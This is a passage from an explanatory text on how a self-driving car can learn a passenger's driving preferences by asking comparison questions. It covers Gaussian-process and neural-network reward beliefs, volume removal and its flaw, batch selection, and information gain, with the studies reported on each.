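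Low alignment can also be harmless. Everyone whose gap weight is less than one and a half times their progress weight prefers to merge ahead. A passenger with a progress weight of 1 and a gap weight of 1.4 has an alignment of 0.58 with one who cares only about progress, but on this merge a car that mistook one for the other would still merge ahead, as both prefer. Ellis and colleagues argue that it would be better to compare what the weights lead to, such as how they rank a set of trajectories.

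Measuring lost reward directly also has a drawback, since a car can do well on the roads where it learned and badly on others. Neither measure works with real people, because nobody knows their true weights. Researchers usually ask them extra questions instead and check how well the car's belief predicts the answers.

### Rewards that are not weighted sums

So far the belief has covered only weighted sums, in which more of a good thing is always better. Many passengers have preferences that don't fit this form. Someone might like a gap of about 50 metres, feel nervous at 20, and get annoyed at 100 because other cars keep pulling in. No weight on the gap can express that preference. An engineer could add a feature for "distance from the ideal gap", but would first have to know the passenger's ideal gap.

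Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, let the belief range over reward functions of almost any smooth shape. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. For any set of drives, it gives a best guess of each one's reward, how uncertain that guess is, and how strongly the guesses are tied together. The ties come from similarity:

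similarity of two drives = exp(−θ × squared distance between their features)

where θ sets how quickly similarity fades. If a passenger likes a drive with a 50-metre gap, the estimate rises for a drive with 55 metres, and hardly changes for one with 150. Answers reveal only differences in reward, so the researchers also subtract a term that fixes the reward of one arbitrary drive at zero.

The car still updates its belief with Bayes' rule, using a choice model much like the softmax but based on the normal distribution. The exact posterior is again intractable, so Bıyık and colleagues use the Laplace approximation instead of sampling. They find the most probable reward values given all the answers, measure how sharply the probability falls away around that peak, and replace the true posterior with a normal distribution that has the same peak location and sharpness. The result is again a Gaussian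 process, which the car can update after the next answer.

The features in a driving simulation were the distance to another car, the speed, the heading and the distance to the lane centre. When the simulated person's reward included squares and products of these features, the Gaussian process predicted answers better than a linear belief, whose accuracy depended on how close the true reward was to linear. When the true reward was linear, the linear belief learned faster, but the Gaussian process caught up. Each comparison used only five simulated people.

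They then asked ten people to teach a robot arm a kind of mini-golf. Each person secretly assigned scores to eight targets. The robot had data only on the speed and angle of its shots, and it asked 15 questions with each method. The Gaussian process correctly predicted 74 per cent of the answers to new questions, against 62 per cent for the linear belief. On a scale from 1 to 9, people rated the Gaussian process's final shot 6.9 and the linear belief's 3.4. In this game, the more flexible Gaussian process did better even with random questions, at 5.1, than the linear belief did with carefully chosen ones.

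The game suits the Gaussian process, though, because a linear reward over speed and angle is always highest for an extreme shot and so can't represent a preference for a target in the middle. The prediction test also had only five questions per person. The study shows that a linear belief can fail badly when the features are crude, but it can't show how often that happens in driving, where engineers have spent years choosing features.

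A Gaussian process is more flexible than a linear belief, but its computation grows with the number of answers and becomes heavy with many features. An engineer also still has to pick the features. The car can infer less about drives unlike any it has asked about. With a linear belief, it applies the weights it learned from a motorway merge to a roundabout as well, whereas a Gaussian process gives it little information about feature values far from those in its questions.

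### Beliefs over neural networks

A neural network could compute the reward from a detailed description of each moment, leaving the engineer fewer features to design, but it has too many unknowns to track easily. Even a small network with two layers of 64 units has 4,096 connection weights between those layers, and a bell-shaped belief over them would need a table of more than 16 million entries to record how they vary together.

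Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, get around this with a method called PreferenceEKF. It rests on evidence that a network can usually solve a task by varying far fewer numbers than it contains. The method first trains the network in the ordinary way on eight answered questions and saves 200 snapshots of its connection strengths along the way. A standard matrix technique, singular value decomposition, extracts the main directions in which the strengths moved. From then on, the network can change only along 200 directions:

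network = final snapshot + (matrix of directions × 200 adjustable numbers)

The belief is now a bell-shaped distribution over 200 numbers, and the table shrinks to 40,000 entries.

The second part is an extended Kalman filter, a tool that engineers have long used to track things like the position of a vehicle from noisy measurements. Here, the hidden quantity is the 200 numbers and each answer is a measurement. The filter predicts the answer from its current best guess, using the Bradley–Terry model, and then corrects the guess:

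new guess = old guess + gain × (actual answer − predicted answer)

The filter's gain is large when its estimates are uncertain and when changing them would change the prediction. Each answer also narrows the distribution, and the filter then adds a little uncertainty before the next answer so that it keeps learning. The filter is called "extended" because it approximates the S-shaped choice curve as a straight line near the current guess.

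The shortcut matters most when the passenger gives a surprising answer. If the filter assigns an answer a probability close to 1, the curve is nearly flat there, so the gain is close to zero and even the opposite answer barely changes the belief. An exact Bayesian update would often change it a lot.

To choose a question, the method draws 100 sets of numbers from the distribution and converts each into a complete reward network. It can then compare the networks' predictions as a linear method compares sampled weights.

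Zhou and Biyik tested this on 12 tasks from a general benchmark for robot control, including simulated running robots, a hand twirling a pen, and mazes. None involves passengers or driving. Software answered the questions using each task's built-in reward, and roughly 5 to 15 per cent of its answers were wrong. Each method used 60 questions after the initial eight.

PreferenceEKF predicted new answers significantly better than an ensemble, which trains several networks separately and treats their disagreement as uncertainty. It also beat dropout, which gets varied predictions from one network by randomly switching off parts of it. The ensemble had only five networks to PreferenceEKF's 100 samples, but the advantage remained when every method used five. PreferenceEKF also trained about five times faster than the ensemble, partly because it needs only the latest answer, while the other methods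 retrain on all of them.

A fourth method, which runs a sampler like Metropolis–Hastings on only the network's last layer, predicted about equally well. But it took 780 minutes, compared with 12 for PreferenceEKF, which would make PreferenceEKF the better choice in a car.

PreferenceEKF did slightly better with chosen questions than with random ones, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.077), whereas the ensemble gained a great deal from chosen questions. A good way of representing the belief may therefore reduce the benefit of choosing questions, at least on these tasks. Robots trained on the rewards from the different methods performed about equally well, even though some methods made better predictions.

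No method did well on real people's answers, which were pooled from many annotators. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to a mixture of preferences that a single-peaked belief can't represent. They designed their method for one person at a time, which suits a car with one passenger, but they haven't yet tested it on one person's real answers. For images, they also started from 150 answered questions instead of eight, which is too many to ask a passenger. A manufacturer could collect those initial answers from volunteers and ask the passenger only the last few questions.

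### Passengers whose preferences change

All these beliefs assume that the passenger has one fixed preference. Suppose a passenger is cautious until another driver cuts in, and then hurried for a while. Over a journey they answer question B ten times, choosing each option five times. A car that assumes a single set of weights will become nearly sure that the passenger is moderate and values progress and gap equally, because ten such answers are about 5,000 times as probable with weights of 1.5 each as with either the hurried or the cautious weights. But the passenger was always either cautious or hurried, and never moderate.

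In *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries*, Basu, Bıyık and colleagues (2019) tried to learn how a person switches between preferences. In their model, a person has several modes, each with its own reward weights. A second set of weights determines how likely the person is to enter each mode after a particular experience on the road. They use the term "reward dynamics" for both sets of weights together.

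An ordinary question shows no history, so it can't reveal a switch between modes. Basu and colleagues therefore use questions with three parts. The person watches a clip that sets the scene, such as another car barging in, then chooses between two continuations of it, and then between two continuations of the one they chose. To find the probability of a pair of answers, the car multiplies the probability of each possible sequence of modes by the probability of the answers under that sequence, and adds up the results. This sum is no longer log-concave, so Basu and colleagues sample with Metropolis–Hastings. They also have to impose an order on the modes, because otherwise swapping the labels "calm" and "rushed" would give a second, equally good explanation of every answer.

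In a driving simulation with two modes and five features, the method recovered both sets of weights for simulated people, even when their answers were noisy. It learned a mode faster if the person was in it more often. Choosing the questions sped up learning for one of the two modes. But the simulations ran for 600 questions, and for as many as 2,000 with noisy answers.

A user study with ten people was less encouraging. The car began with the same belief about each person, which the researchers had built with 50 of the three-part questions. Participants rated drives based on their learned weights higher than drives based on altered or random weights, so the method had learned something about good driving. However, the two modes it learned for each person were almost the same, differing by only 6 to 12 per cent in average reward, and ratings did not clearly depend on mode.

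Basu and colleagues suggest that the questions mostly taught the system what legal driving looks like, and that the simulator may not have been realistic enough to make anyone angry. Both explanations are plausible, and so is the simpler one that these ten people had fairly stable preferences. The study can't distinguish between the three. It does suggest that a car would need many more questions to learn two modes than one. A passenger who wants to hurry today could just tell the car.

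### A narrow belief can be wrong

The moderate passenger illustrates a general weakness of Bayes' rule, which only distributes probability among the candidates it is given. If none of them is right, the probability concentrates on whichever fits the answers best. In the mini-golf study, more questions would have narrowed the linear belief, but it still could not have represented a preference for a target in the middle. In both cases, the belief's entropy falls just as it would if the car were learning what the passenger wants.

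A car can detect some of these errors by comparing its predictions with the passenger's answers. A belief is well calibrated if answers given a probability of 80 per cent occur about 80 per cent of the time. On a simulated walking robot, Zhou and Biyik found that PreferenceEKF had the lowest calibration error of the five methods they compared. A well-calibrated belief can still be wrong. The car that believes its passenger is moderate gives each drive in question B a 50 per cent chance, and the passenger does pick each one half the time. The car would detect the error only by comparing the passenger's other answers with those given just after another driver cut in.

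The car can check its predictions without asking extra questions by recording each one before the passenger answers. But if it only asks questions whose answers it can't predict, the test is weak because neither answer would be surprising. It also has to ask a few questions whose answers it can predict confidently. If it is 95 per cent sure of each of five answers, it should get two or more wrong by chance only about 2 per cent of the time, so that many errors would be good reason to doubt its features or its choice model.

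## Volume removal: ruling out as many hypotheses as possible

A useful question rules out many hypotheses about the passenger's preferences, whichever answer the passenger gives. In 2017, Sadigh and colleagues used this idea to develop a method for a simulated car to choose its own questions.

### Cutting the space of weights

With two features, a single angle describes the weights. It runs from 0 degrees for a passenger who cares only about progress to 90 degrees for one who cares only about the gap. Suppose for now that passengers never make mistakes and that the car treats every angle in this range as equally plausible.

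The motorway merge cuts this range at 56 degrees, where the gap weight is one and a half times the progress weight. If the passenger merges behind, the car can rule out everything below 56 degrees, or 63 per cent of the range. If the passenger merges ahead, it can rule out only the other 37 per cent. Question B, which trades 30 metres of progress against 30 metres of gap, cuts the range at 45 degrees and rules out half of it either way. If the passenger picks the first drive in B, the angles from 0 to 45 remain, and the next question should cut those in half too, for example by offering 12 metres of progress for 30 metres of gap. With more features, the weights fill a ball in more dimensions and each question slices it with a flat surface through the centre, which is where the word "volume" comes from.

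Real passengers do make mistakes, so the car updates its belief with Bayes' rule instead. Before it rescales the new probabilities, they add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the volume removed. The criterion is

score = the smaller of: average of (1 − P(first)), average of (1 − P(second))

where the averages run over the weights sampled from the car's belief. The first average is the volume that the car removes if the passenger picks the first drive, and the second is the volume it removes if they pick the second. By maximizing the smaller of the two, the car guards against getting the less helpful answer.

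Volume removal ranks the three questions sensibly. If the passenger is equally likely to be the hurried or the cautious one, question B scores 0.5, the motorway merge scores 0.37, and question C, in which the first drive is better on both counts, scores only 0.002.

### Building the two drives

The car can synthesize drives instead of choosing from a list of recorded ones. Sadigh and colleagues had it search over the starting state, the behaviour of the other cars, and two sequences of steering and speed commands. A simulation computes each moment from the previous one and the commands, so the car could physically perform any drive the search finds. The search starts with some set of commands and keeps adjusting them to raise the score until no small adjustment helps.

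Searching over the traffic as well as the commands matters because what the car learns depends strongly on the situations it asks about. On an empty road, no question could reveal the gap weight, but the search can put another car alongside if that makes a better question.

But a drive can obey the laws of motion and still be one that no passenger would want, such as a slow zigzag across two lanes. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) points out that neither volume removal nor information gain directly favors realistic drives. It instead has the car draw a few sets of weights from the belief, work out the best drive for each, and show the passenger those drives, so that each is one some plausible passenger would choose. This gives the car less control over how much each answer rules out, but it seems a good trade for a car, since passengers may not take a question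 about zigzagging seriously.

### One question at a time

Finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable, because the car would have to consider every possible answer to every question and what to ask next in each case. The car therefore chooses questions greedily. It finds the best single question, asks it, updates its belief based on the answer, and repeats the process.

Greedy methods can perform very badly, but a property called submodularity protects this one. Submodularity means that questions have diminishing returns, so a question never removes more volume late in a sequence than it would have removed earlier. For example, question B rules out 45 degrees if the car asks it first. If the passenger has already chosen to merge behind, only the angles above 56 degrees remain, and B rules out nothing.

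Suppose that the best possible strategy removes a certain volume with ten questions. Because of diminishing returns, at every point there must be some question that closes at least a tenth of the remaining distance to that volume, and the greedy car asks one at least as good. The distance therefore shrinks to nine tenths, then to nine tenths of that, and so on. Sadigh and colleagues used this kind of argument to bound the number of questions:

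volume removed ≥ (1 − ε) × what the best strategy removes, after ln(1/ε) times as many questions

The greedy car needs at most about 23 questions to remove 90 per cent of what the best strategy removes with ten. The theorem assumes that the car finds the best question at each step and that its samples represent the belief exactly, neither of which is quite true.

In the driving simulator, the method learned the right weights faster than asking random questions or choosing from drives that the car hadn't synthesized for the purpose. Sadigh and colleagues then tried it with real people and found that their learned preferences were much alike. That may be due more to the simulator than to the people, since its features mostly described things drivers agree on, such as staying in lane and not hitting other cars.

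### Why questions come in batches

The method is slow because the car has to draw new samples from its belief after every answer and then search for the next pair of drives, while the passenger waits. When Stanford ILIAD researchers timed it, producing one question took an average of 79.2 seconds in a driving simulator with four features and 149 seconds in a simulated ball-tossing task. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* reports that participants in a study that synthesized questions this way complained about the speed.

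The ILIAD researchers cut the average time per question in the driving simulator to about 5.5 seconds by producing ten questions at once. At that rate, 150 questions take about 14 minutes instead of over three hours. Several people can also answer the questions in a batch at the same time, which helps a manufacturer learn what a group has in common but doesn't help a single passenger.

The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the batch methods, as the researchers acknowledge. The batch methods chose from a pool of 500,000 random pairs of drives whose features had been computed in advance, whereas the original method searched for new drives each time, so part of the saving comes from the pool. But even with such a pool, the original method would need to redraw its samples after each answer.

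When the car chooses questions in a batch, it can't use the answer to the first question to choose the second. If it picks the ten highest-scoring questions, many will be near-duplicates. For example, a question that trades 29 metres of progress for 29 metres of gap scores as well as question B, but anyone who has answered B has more or less answered it already.

The ILIAD researchers compared four ways of choosing a batch of questions. All four represent a question as a point whose coordinates are its feature differences, so B is (3, −3), and they treat questions with nearby points as similar.

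- *Greedy selection* takes the ten highest scores and ignores the duplicates.
- *Medoid selection* shortlists the 200 highest-scoring questions, sorts them into ten clusters of similar questions, and takes the most central one from each cluster. This central question is called a medoid. An average of the cluster wouldn't do, because it might not correspond to any question on the list.
- *Boundary medoid selection* does the same, but first discards every question that isn't on the outer edge of the shortlist, which spreads the batch out further.
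- *Successive elimination* finds the two most similar questions on the shortlist, drops the one with the lower score, and repeats this until ten are left.

Measuring distance this way misses one kind of duplicate. If the car swaps the two drives in question B, the point moves from (3, −3) to (−3, 3), which is far away, although the question is the same. A car that uses any of these methods should first put the two drives within each question in a standard order.

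The researchers tested the methods on an artificial task in which the commands set the features directly, with simulated people who sometimes made mistakes. Over ten runs, successive elimination did best, followed by boundary medoids, medoids and greedy selection. Greedy selection was significantly worse than the other three, and successive elimination was significantly better than medoids. The other differences among the four could be due to chance. All four beat random questions, but none did as well as choosing one question at a time.

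In the driving simulator, the batch methods performed similarly. In two other tasks, landing a spacecraft and tossing a ball, asking one question at a time did surprisingly badly. The researchers suspect that its search for new questions got stuck on mediocre ones, a problem that choosing from a pool avoids.

The theoretical guarantee is much weaker for batches. Greedy selection and successive elimination always keep the highest-scoring question, because they drop a question only in favour of a better one. The guarantee for asking one question at a time therefore still applies to one question in each batch. In the worst case, the other nine questions in a batch of ten are useless, and the 23 questions in the earlier example become 230. Real batches are unlikely to be that wasteful, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

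### Batches that repel duplicates

All these methods deal with score and similarity in separate steps. Bıyık, Anari and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes*, combined them in one formula. A determinantal point process is a probability distribution over sets of items in which similar items repel each other. For a batch of two questions, in its simplest form,

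P(batch) ∝ (first score)² × (second score)² × (1 − similarity²)

where similarity runs from 0 to 1. For larger batches, the expression becomes the determinant of a table that holds the scores and similarities of all the questions. Geometrically, each question is an arrow whose length is its score, and arrows for similar questions point in similar directions. The determinant is the square of the volume that the arrows span, which is large only if the arrows are long and point in different directions.

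Suppose one batch has two near-duplicate questions that both score 0.5 and have a similarity of 0.99, while another has two questions that score 0.5 and 0.3 and have a similarity of 0.2. The second batch is about 17 times as probable, even though one of its questions is clearly worse. Two extra parameters set how much the scores and the diversity count. The car can also take the questions from earlier batches into account, so that new ones differ from those too.

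The car should use the most probable batch rather than a random one, but finding it exactly is intractable. A simple approximation builds the batch one question at a time, each time adding the question that increases the volume most. Bıyık and colleagues also developed an approximation with a better guarantee. On four simulated robotics tasks, their method beat all four earlier batch methods, and all but one of the differences were statistically significant. But an engineer has to tune its parameters, which successive elimination doesn't require.

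### Ten people and 150 questions

The Stanford ILIAD researchers also tried batches on ten real people, using successive elimination to choose the questions. Each person answered 150 questions about drives in the simulator. The features were staying in lane, speed, keeping a straight heading, and avoiding collisions.

About 70 questions were enough for the car to drive safely and sensibly. The researchers made the task easier by fixing the car's speed and letting it choose only the steering. They judged success by watching the car drive rather than by checking its predictions against new answers.

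As in the 2017 study, the users' preferences were very similar. Two of the ten differed slightly. One preferred a collision to leaving the road, and the other regarded some collisions as near misses and thought them acceptable if the car kept up its speed. The car's belief about these two remained less certain after all 150 answers. The researchers suggest that their answers could reflect a more aggressive driving style. The simulator's pictures may also have made it unclear what counted as a collision, which would make the answers noisier for reasons unrelated to driving style.

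Either way, most of the 70 questions seem to have taught the car things that any manufacturer already knows. A car that already knew to stay on the road and avoid other cars could use its questions to learn the preferences that differ between passengers. The study doesn't show how many questions such a car would need. The number could be well below 70, but it could also be higher than one would hope, because differences in taste are subtler than the difference between safe driving and crashing, and the car would need more detailed features to represent them.

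The car learns more from the first few questions than from later ones. The ILIAD system began with a batch of random questions, which is a poor use of the passenger's time. The researchers propose starting with small batches and making them larger over time. The car could then use the first answers to choose other early questions, and the passenger would wait less later, when the car learns less from each answer.

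### Two identical drives get the top score

In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues showed that the volume removal criterion is flawed because a question that shows the passenger the same drive twice gets the highest possible score.

They used a slightly different version of the score, which also covers questions with more than two drives. Write p₁, p₂ and so on for the car's predicted probability of each answer, averaged over its belief. If the passenger gives the first answer, the car removes a volume of 1 − p₁, and it expects this to happen with probability p₁. The expected volume removed is therefore

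score = p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + … = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

With two drives, this ranks questions in the same order as the original score, because both rise as the two probabilities get closer to one half.

For a question with K drives, the K probabilities add up to 1. The sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, which makes it K × (1/K)² = 1/K. No question can therefore score more than 1 − 1/K, which is 0.5 for two drives and 0.75 for four. If all K drives are identical, then under the choice model every passenger picks each one with probability 1/K, whatever their weights. So identical drives always reach the maximum score, even though the car learns nothing from the answer.

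Few people would notice the problem if it affected only identical drives, since a programmer could just forbid them. But it extends to drives that are nearly identical. In question A, where only one metre is at stake each way, the two passengers' probabilities of picking the first drive (0.525 and 0.475) average 0.5. So do those in question B (0.953 and 0.047). Both questions score 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5, the highest score possible. (The published proof contains a line that squares each person's probabilities before averaging them. The theorem holds either way, but on that reading B would score only 0.09. The formula that the software uses averages first.)

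The table shows what happens to the car's belief when the passenger picks the first drive, before the car rescales it.

| Question | Left on "hurried" (from 0.5) | Left on "cautious" (from 0.5) | Volume removed | P(hurried) after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical drives | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0.525 |
| B | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.953 |

All three questions remove half the volume. Question B removes nearly all of it from one passenger. The identical drives remove the same amount from each passenger, so rescaling restores the original probabilities. The score depends only on how much probability the car removes, not on which passengers it comes from.

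This flaw appears only when the choice model allows for noise. If the passenger never errs, as in the opening example, an answer either leaves a set of weights alone or removes it entirely. With noise, the choice of a passenger who is indifferent between two drives is as hard to predict as that of a passenger the car has no information about.

The flaw also makes the guarantee less useful. A car that showed ten pairs of identical drives would remove half the remaining volume each time, or 99.9 per cent in total. This would fully satisfy the theorem, even though the car's belief would not have changed.

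Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a household robot learning how fast to reach for a plate. The robot treats every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally plausible, so it tries to halve the range by asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. The answer would in theory settle which half contains the right speed, but nobody can see the difference between the two speeds.

### Why it worked anyway

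Volume removal learned people's preferences in earlier experiments even though its ideal question, a pair of identical drives, is worthless. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the imperfect search. The score has many peaks, and a search that moves uphill in small steps stops at the first one it reaches. That peak is rarely a pair of identical drives, and many of the lower peaks are informative questions. If this explanation is right, a better search algorithm would make the car's questions worse.

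There may be a further reason. To speed up their sampling, the Stanford ILIAD researchers replaced the softmax model with a simpler function:

P(answer) ≈ the smaller of 1 and exp(reward of the chosen drive − reward of the other)

The shortcut's values for the two answers add up to more than 1, so they aren't true probabilities. But if the car also uses them to score questions, it no longer favours identical drives. When the drives are identical, both answers get a value of 1, so neither removes any volume and the question scores zero. Question A scores about 0.05, the motorway merge 0.32 and question B 0.48. The shortcut penalizes weights only as far as they make the passenger's answer a mistake, and when two drives are almost equally good, neither answer is much of a mistake. Bıyık and colleagues' theorem concerns the exact softmax model, and in their experiments with volume removal, the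 car often did show people drives that were almost equally good.

Choosing questions in batches may also have helped. In a sketch the ILIAD researchers drew to explain their methods, the highest-scoring questions cluster near the centre of a plot of feature differences. If that centre is zero, as one would expect, these questions compare drives that hardly differ. Methods that spread out a batch to avoid duplicate questions would then also avoid nearly identical drives, especially the method that keeps only questions on the outer edge. This could partly explain why these methods beat greedy selection, though nobody seems to have tested it.

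### Letting the passenger call it a tie

An obvious fix is to let the passenger answer "about equal". People who see two identical drives will often choose that answer, which makes their response more predictable and should lower the question's score.

With the threshold δ set to 1, if the two drives are identical, the car assigns a probability of 46 per cent to "about equal" and 27 per cent to each of the other two answers. The question scores 0.642, below the maximum of 0.667 for three answers, so identical drives are no longer the best choice.

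However, it doesn't work for every threshold. Questions score highest when their three answers are equally likely, which is true of two identical drives when δ is ln 2, or about 0.69. For any smaller δ, identical drives still score highest, because every other question makes "about equal" even less likely and so makes the three answers less evenly likely. A car whose passengers notice small differences would therefore still ask them to compare identical drives.

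Even at δ = 1, the criterion favours the wrong questions. When the hurried and the cautious passenger are equally likely, a trade of 13 metres of progress for 13 metres of gap scores best. The passenger will answer "about equal" a third of the time, which tells the car nothing about which passenger it has. Any other answer makes it 86 per cent sure. Question B draws "about equal" only 10 per cent of the time, and any other answer makes the car 98 per cent sure. Yet B scores 0.586, less than two identical drives score.

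The extra answer therefore mitigates the problem but doesn't remove its cause. The criterion favours questions whose answers the car can't predict, without accounting for whether the passenger knows the answer. In their 2024 paper, *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, the ILIAD researchers replaced volume removal with information gain, citing these failures and consistently better results. A driving controller published in 2026 still uses volume removal.

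## Information gain: questions the car cannot predict and the person can answer

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car asking whether its passenger prefers to merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. The car could instead ask about 22 and 28. The answer would still indicate whether the passenger prefers a speed above or below 25, but most passengers would know which they prefer.

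Information gain is a selection criterion that favours the second kind of question. It scores a question by how much the car expects the answer to reduce the entropy of its belief:

information gain = entropy of the belief now − expected entropy of the belief after the answer

Suppose again that the passenger is equally likely to be the hurried or the cautious one, so the car's belief has an entropy of 1 bit. The car asks about the motorway merge. With probability 0.63, the passenger chooses to merge ahead, which leaves the car 78.5 per cent sure that they are hurried and reduces the entropy to 0.75 bits. With probability 0.37, the passenger chooses to merge behind, which leaves the car 97.6 per cent sure that they are cautious and reduces the entropy to 0.16 bits. The expected entropy after the answer is 0.63 × 0.75 + 0.37 × 0.16 = 0.53 bits, so the question's expected information gain is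 0.47 bits.

### The same score, computed from the answers

The formula has a second form, which is easier to compute and shows why the criterion avoids questions that people can't answer. Entropy is the average of −log₂ P, so the information gain is the average, over all possible weights and answers, of

log₂ P(weights after the answer) − log₂ P(weights before it)

By Bayes' rule, an answer multiplies the probability of the weights by P(answer given the weights) / P(answer), where P(answer) is the car's prediction, averaged over its belief. The difference above is therefore equal to

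log₂ P(answer given the weights) − log₂ P(answer)

Averaging the two terms separately gives

information gain = entropy of the car's prediction − average entropy of the person's own choice

The first term is the car's uncertainty about what the passenger will say. The second is the passenger's own uncertainty when answering. The car can't observe the passenger's uncertainty, so it uses the choice model to calculate it for each set of weights it considers possible, then averages the results.

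| Question | Car's uncertainty (bits) | Person's uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical drives | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A (1 metre at stake each way) | 1 | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| B (30 metres at stake each way) | 1 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| C (first drive better on both counts) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Motorway merge | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

Question A is almost worthless because neither the car nor the passenger can predict the answer at all. Question C is the easiest of the five for the passenger, but it is worthless because the car can already predict the answer. Question B scores well because the car can't predict which drive the passenger will pick, while either passenger would be fairly sure.

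For questions with two drives, the first term ranks questions in the same order as volume removal, since both are highest when the car's prediction is 50:50. Only subtracting the second term makes information gain rank questions differently. Volume removal gives two identical drives the highest possible score, but information gain gives them zero, which is the lowest possible score since it can't be negative.

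Information gain also works better than volume removal when passengers can answer "about equal". With the threshold δ set to 1, volume removal ranked a trade of 13 metres of progress for 13 metres of gap first, two identical drives second and question B last. Information gain gives B 0.77 bits, the 13-metre trade 0.28 bits and the identical drives zero. B scores slightly higher when "about equal" is allowed, because some passengers who would have picked the wrong drive give that answer instead.

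The second term is an average, so a question can score well even if some passengers would find it impossible to answer. A passenger with equal weights of 1.5 is indifferent between the drives in question B. If the car assigns this passenger the same probability as each of the other two, B still has an information gain of 0.48 bits. But if this passenger is the one in the car, they are equally likely to choose either drive.

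The score is also only as accurate as the choice model. If the passenger is on the phone and answers with a noise parameter of β = 0.1, question B should score 0.016 bits, but a car that assumes β = 1 will score it at 0.72 bits. Bıyık and colleagues call this dependence the main limitation of their method.

### Estimating it from samples

In practice, the car represents its belief by M sampled sets of weights. To score a question, it uses

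information gain ≈ (1/M) × sum, over samples and answers, of P(answer) × log₂(P(answer) / average P(answer))

where P(answer) comes from the choice model with that sample's weights, and the average runs over all M samples. If the hurried and the cautious passenger are the only two samples, each contributes the same amount to the score of question B:

0.953 × log₂(0.953 / 0.5) + 0.047 × log₂(0.047 / 0.5) ≈ 0.72

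The result is the exact information gain for a belief made up of only those M samples, so the only error comes from how imperfectly they represent the real belief. It requires the same order of computation as volume removal, because both criteria need the probability of every answer under every sample.

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) explain in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* why the second form is much more practical than the first. The first form requires the entropy of a belief over many unknowns, which is hard to estimate from samples without bias. For a Gaussian process, which has infinitely many unknowns, that entropy isn't well defined. The first form also requires an updated belief for every possible answer to every question, so a car choosing among 500,000 two-way questions would have to compute a million updated beliefs. The second form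 needs only the present belief and the entropies of a few two-way choices.

### An old idea

The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed measuring experiments by their information gain in 1956. Paninski used the same objective to choose experiments one at a time, and found similar ideas in statistics, computer vision and machine learning. David MacKay discussed several versions for machine learning in 1992, in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*. Houlsby and colleagues used the second form to choose questions for Gaussian processes and showed how to apply it to preferences between pairs of items. They named it Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, because the best question is one on which the plausible passengers confidently disagree. In 2026, Zhou and Biyik still used this criterion to choose questions when a neural network computes the reward.

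Houlsby and colleagues described a similar flaw in an older method, maximum entropy sampling, eight years before Bıyık and colleagues proved that volume removal gives its top score to two identical drives. Maximum entropy sampling keeps only the first term. This is harmless if every measurement is equally noisy, because the second term is then the same for all of them and doesn't affect the ranking. But when some answers are noisier than others, the method can't distinguish uncertainty about what is being learned from noise in the answers, so it keeps selecting borderline cases.

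MacKay also warned that the criteria assume the hypothesis space is correct, which he thought might prove to be their main weakness. This applies to every version of the idea. If a car's features leave out slow lorries, the car will look for the questions that most quickly settle whether the passenger is hurried or cautious, even when the passenger's answers depend on the lorries.

### Tests on simulated users

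In a 2019 study, Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal on four simulated tasks: driving on a road with another car, an abstract control problem, a robot tossing an object into baskets, and a wheeled Fetch robot reaching past an obstacle with its single arm.

For each task, the researchers drew 100 sets of reward weights at random and simulated a user with each. The users' answers followed the softmax model, or its extended version when "about equal" was available. For both criteria, the researchers chose from the same 500,000 questions, generated with random commands, and represented the belief by 100 samples.

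Information gain learned the weights faster on all four tasks, as measured by the alignment score, whether or not users could answer "about equal". The driving result does not depend on the fixed pool of questions. When Bıyık and colleagues repeated the comparison with a search over all possible commands, information gain again learned faster on every task they tested. They left out only the Fetch arm, because the search would have taken too long.

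The simulated users also made fewer mistakes with information gain. A mistake here means picking the drive that is worse under the user's own weights. The table gives the average number of mistakes per user, with the number of "about equal" answers in brackets.

| Task | Information gain, forced choice | Volume removal, forced choice | Information gain, tie allowed | Volume removal, tie allowed |
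|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 3.5 | 5.3 | 1.7 (9.0) | 2.2 (11.0) |
| Abstract control | 2.8 | 6.0 | 1.1 (6.3) | 2.8 (11.4) |
| Tossing | 3.3 | 5.6 | 1.3 (8.8) | 2.0 (10.7) |
| Fetch arm | 3.5 | 5.1 | 1.6 (9.1) | 2.1 (11.3) |

In the driving task, users who had to choose one of two options made about a third fewer mistakes with information gain than with volume removal. The improvement was larger in the abstract task, where information gain cut mistakes by more than half. When driving users could also call a tie, the difference between the methods shrank to half a mistake per user. Adding the tie option to volume removal prevented more mistakes than switching to information gain did, though largely because users called a tie where they would otherwise have made a mistake.

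The reduction in mistakes came mostly in the early questions. This probably helped learning, because early answers determine which questions the car asks next.

Information gain led to only slightly fewer mistakes than random questions. Random questions are fairly easy because two random drives usually differ enough for a user to choose between them. Volume removal seems to choose unusually hard questions, which information gain merely avoids. Information gain's advantage over random questions must therefore come mainly from the other term, which avoids questions whose answers the car could have predicted.

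These simulations are a fair test of the mathematics, but the simulated users answered exactly as the choice model predicts, with the amount of noise that the car assumed. Bıyık and colleagues also had to question real people, who might find a question hard for reasons the model leaves out.

### Tests on people

Fifteen people took part in the driving and tossing simulations, and 12 worked with a real Fetch robot. Each participant first ranked the features, described in plain language, which was meant to keep their answers consistent. They then answered 30 questions for the task, each of which required them to pick one of two options. Each method had chosen 15 of the questions, which appeared in random order, and participants didn't know which method had chosen which. After every question, they rated how easy it had been to choose, from 1 to 7, and said whether they could tell the options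 apart.

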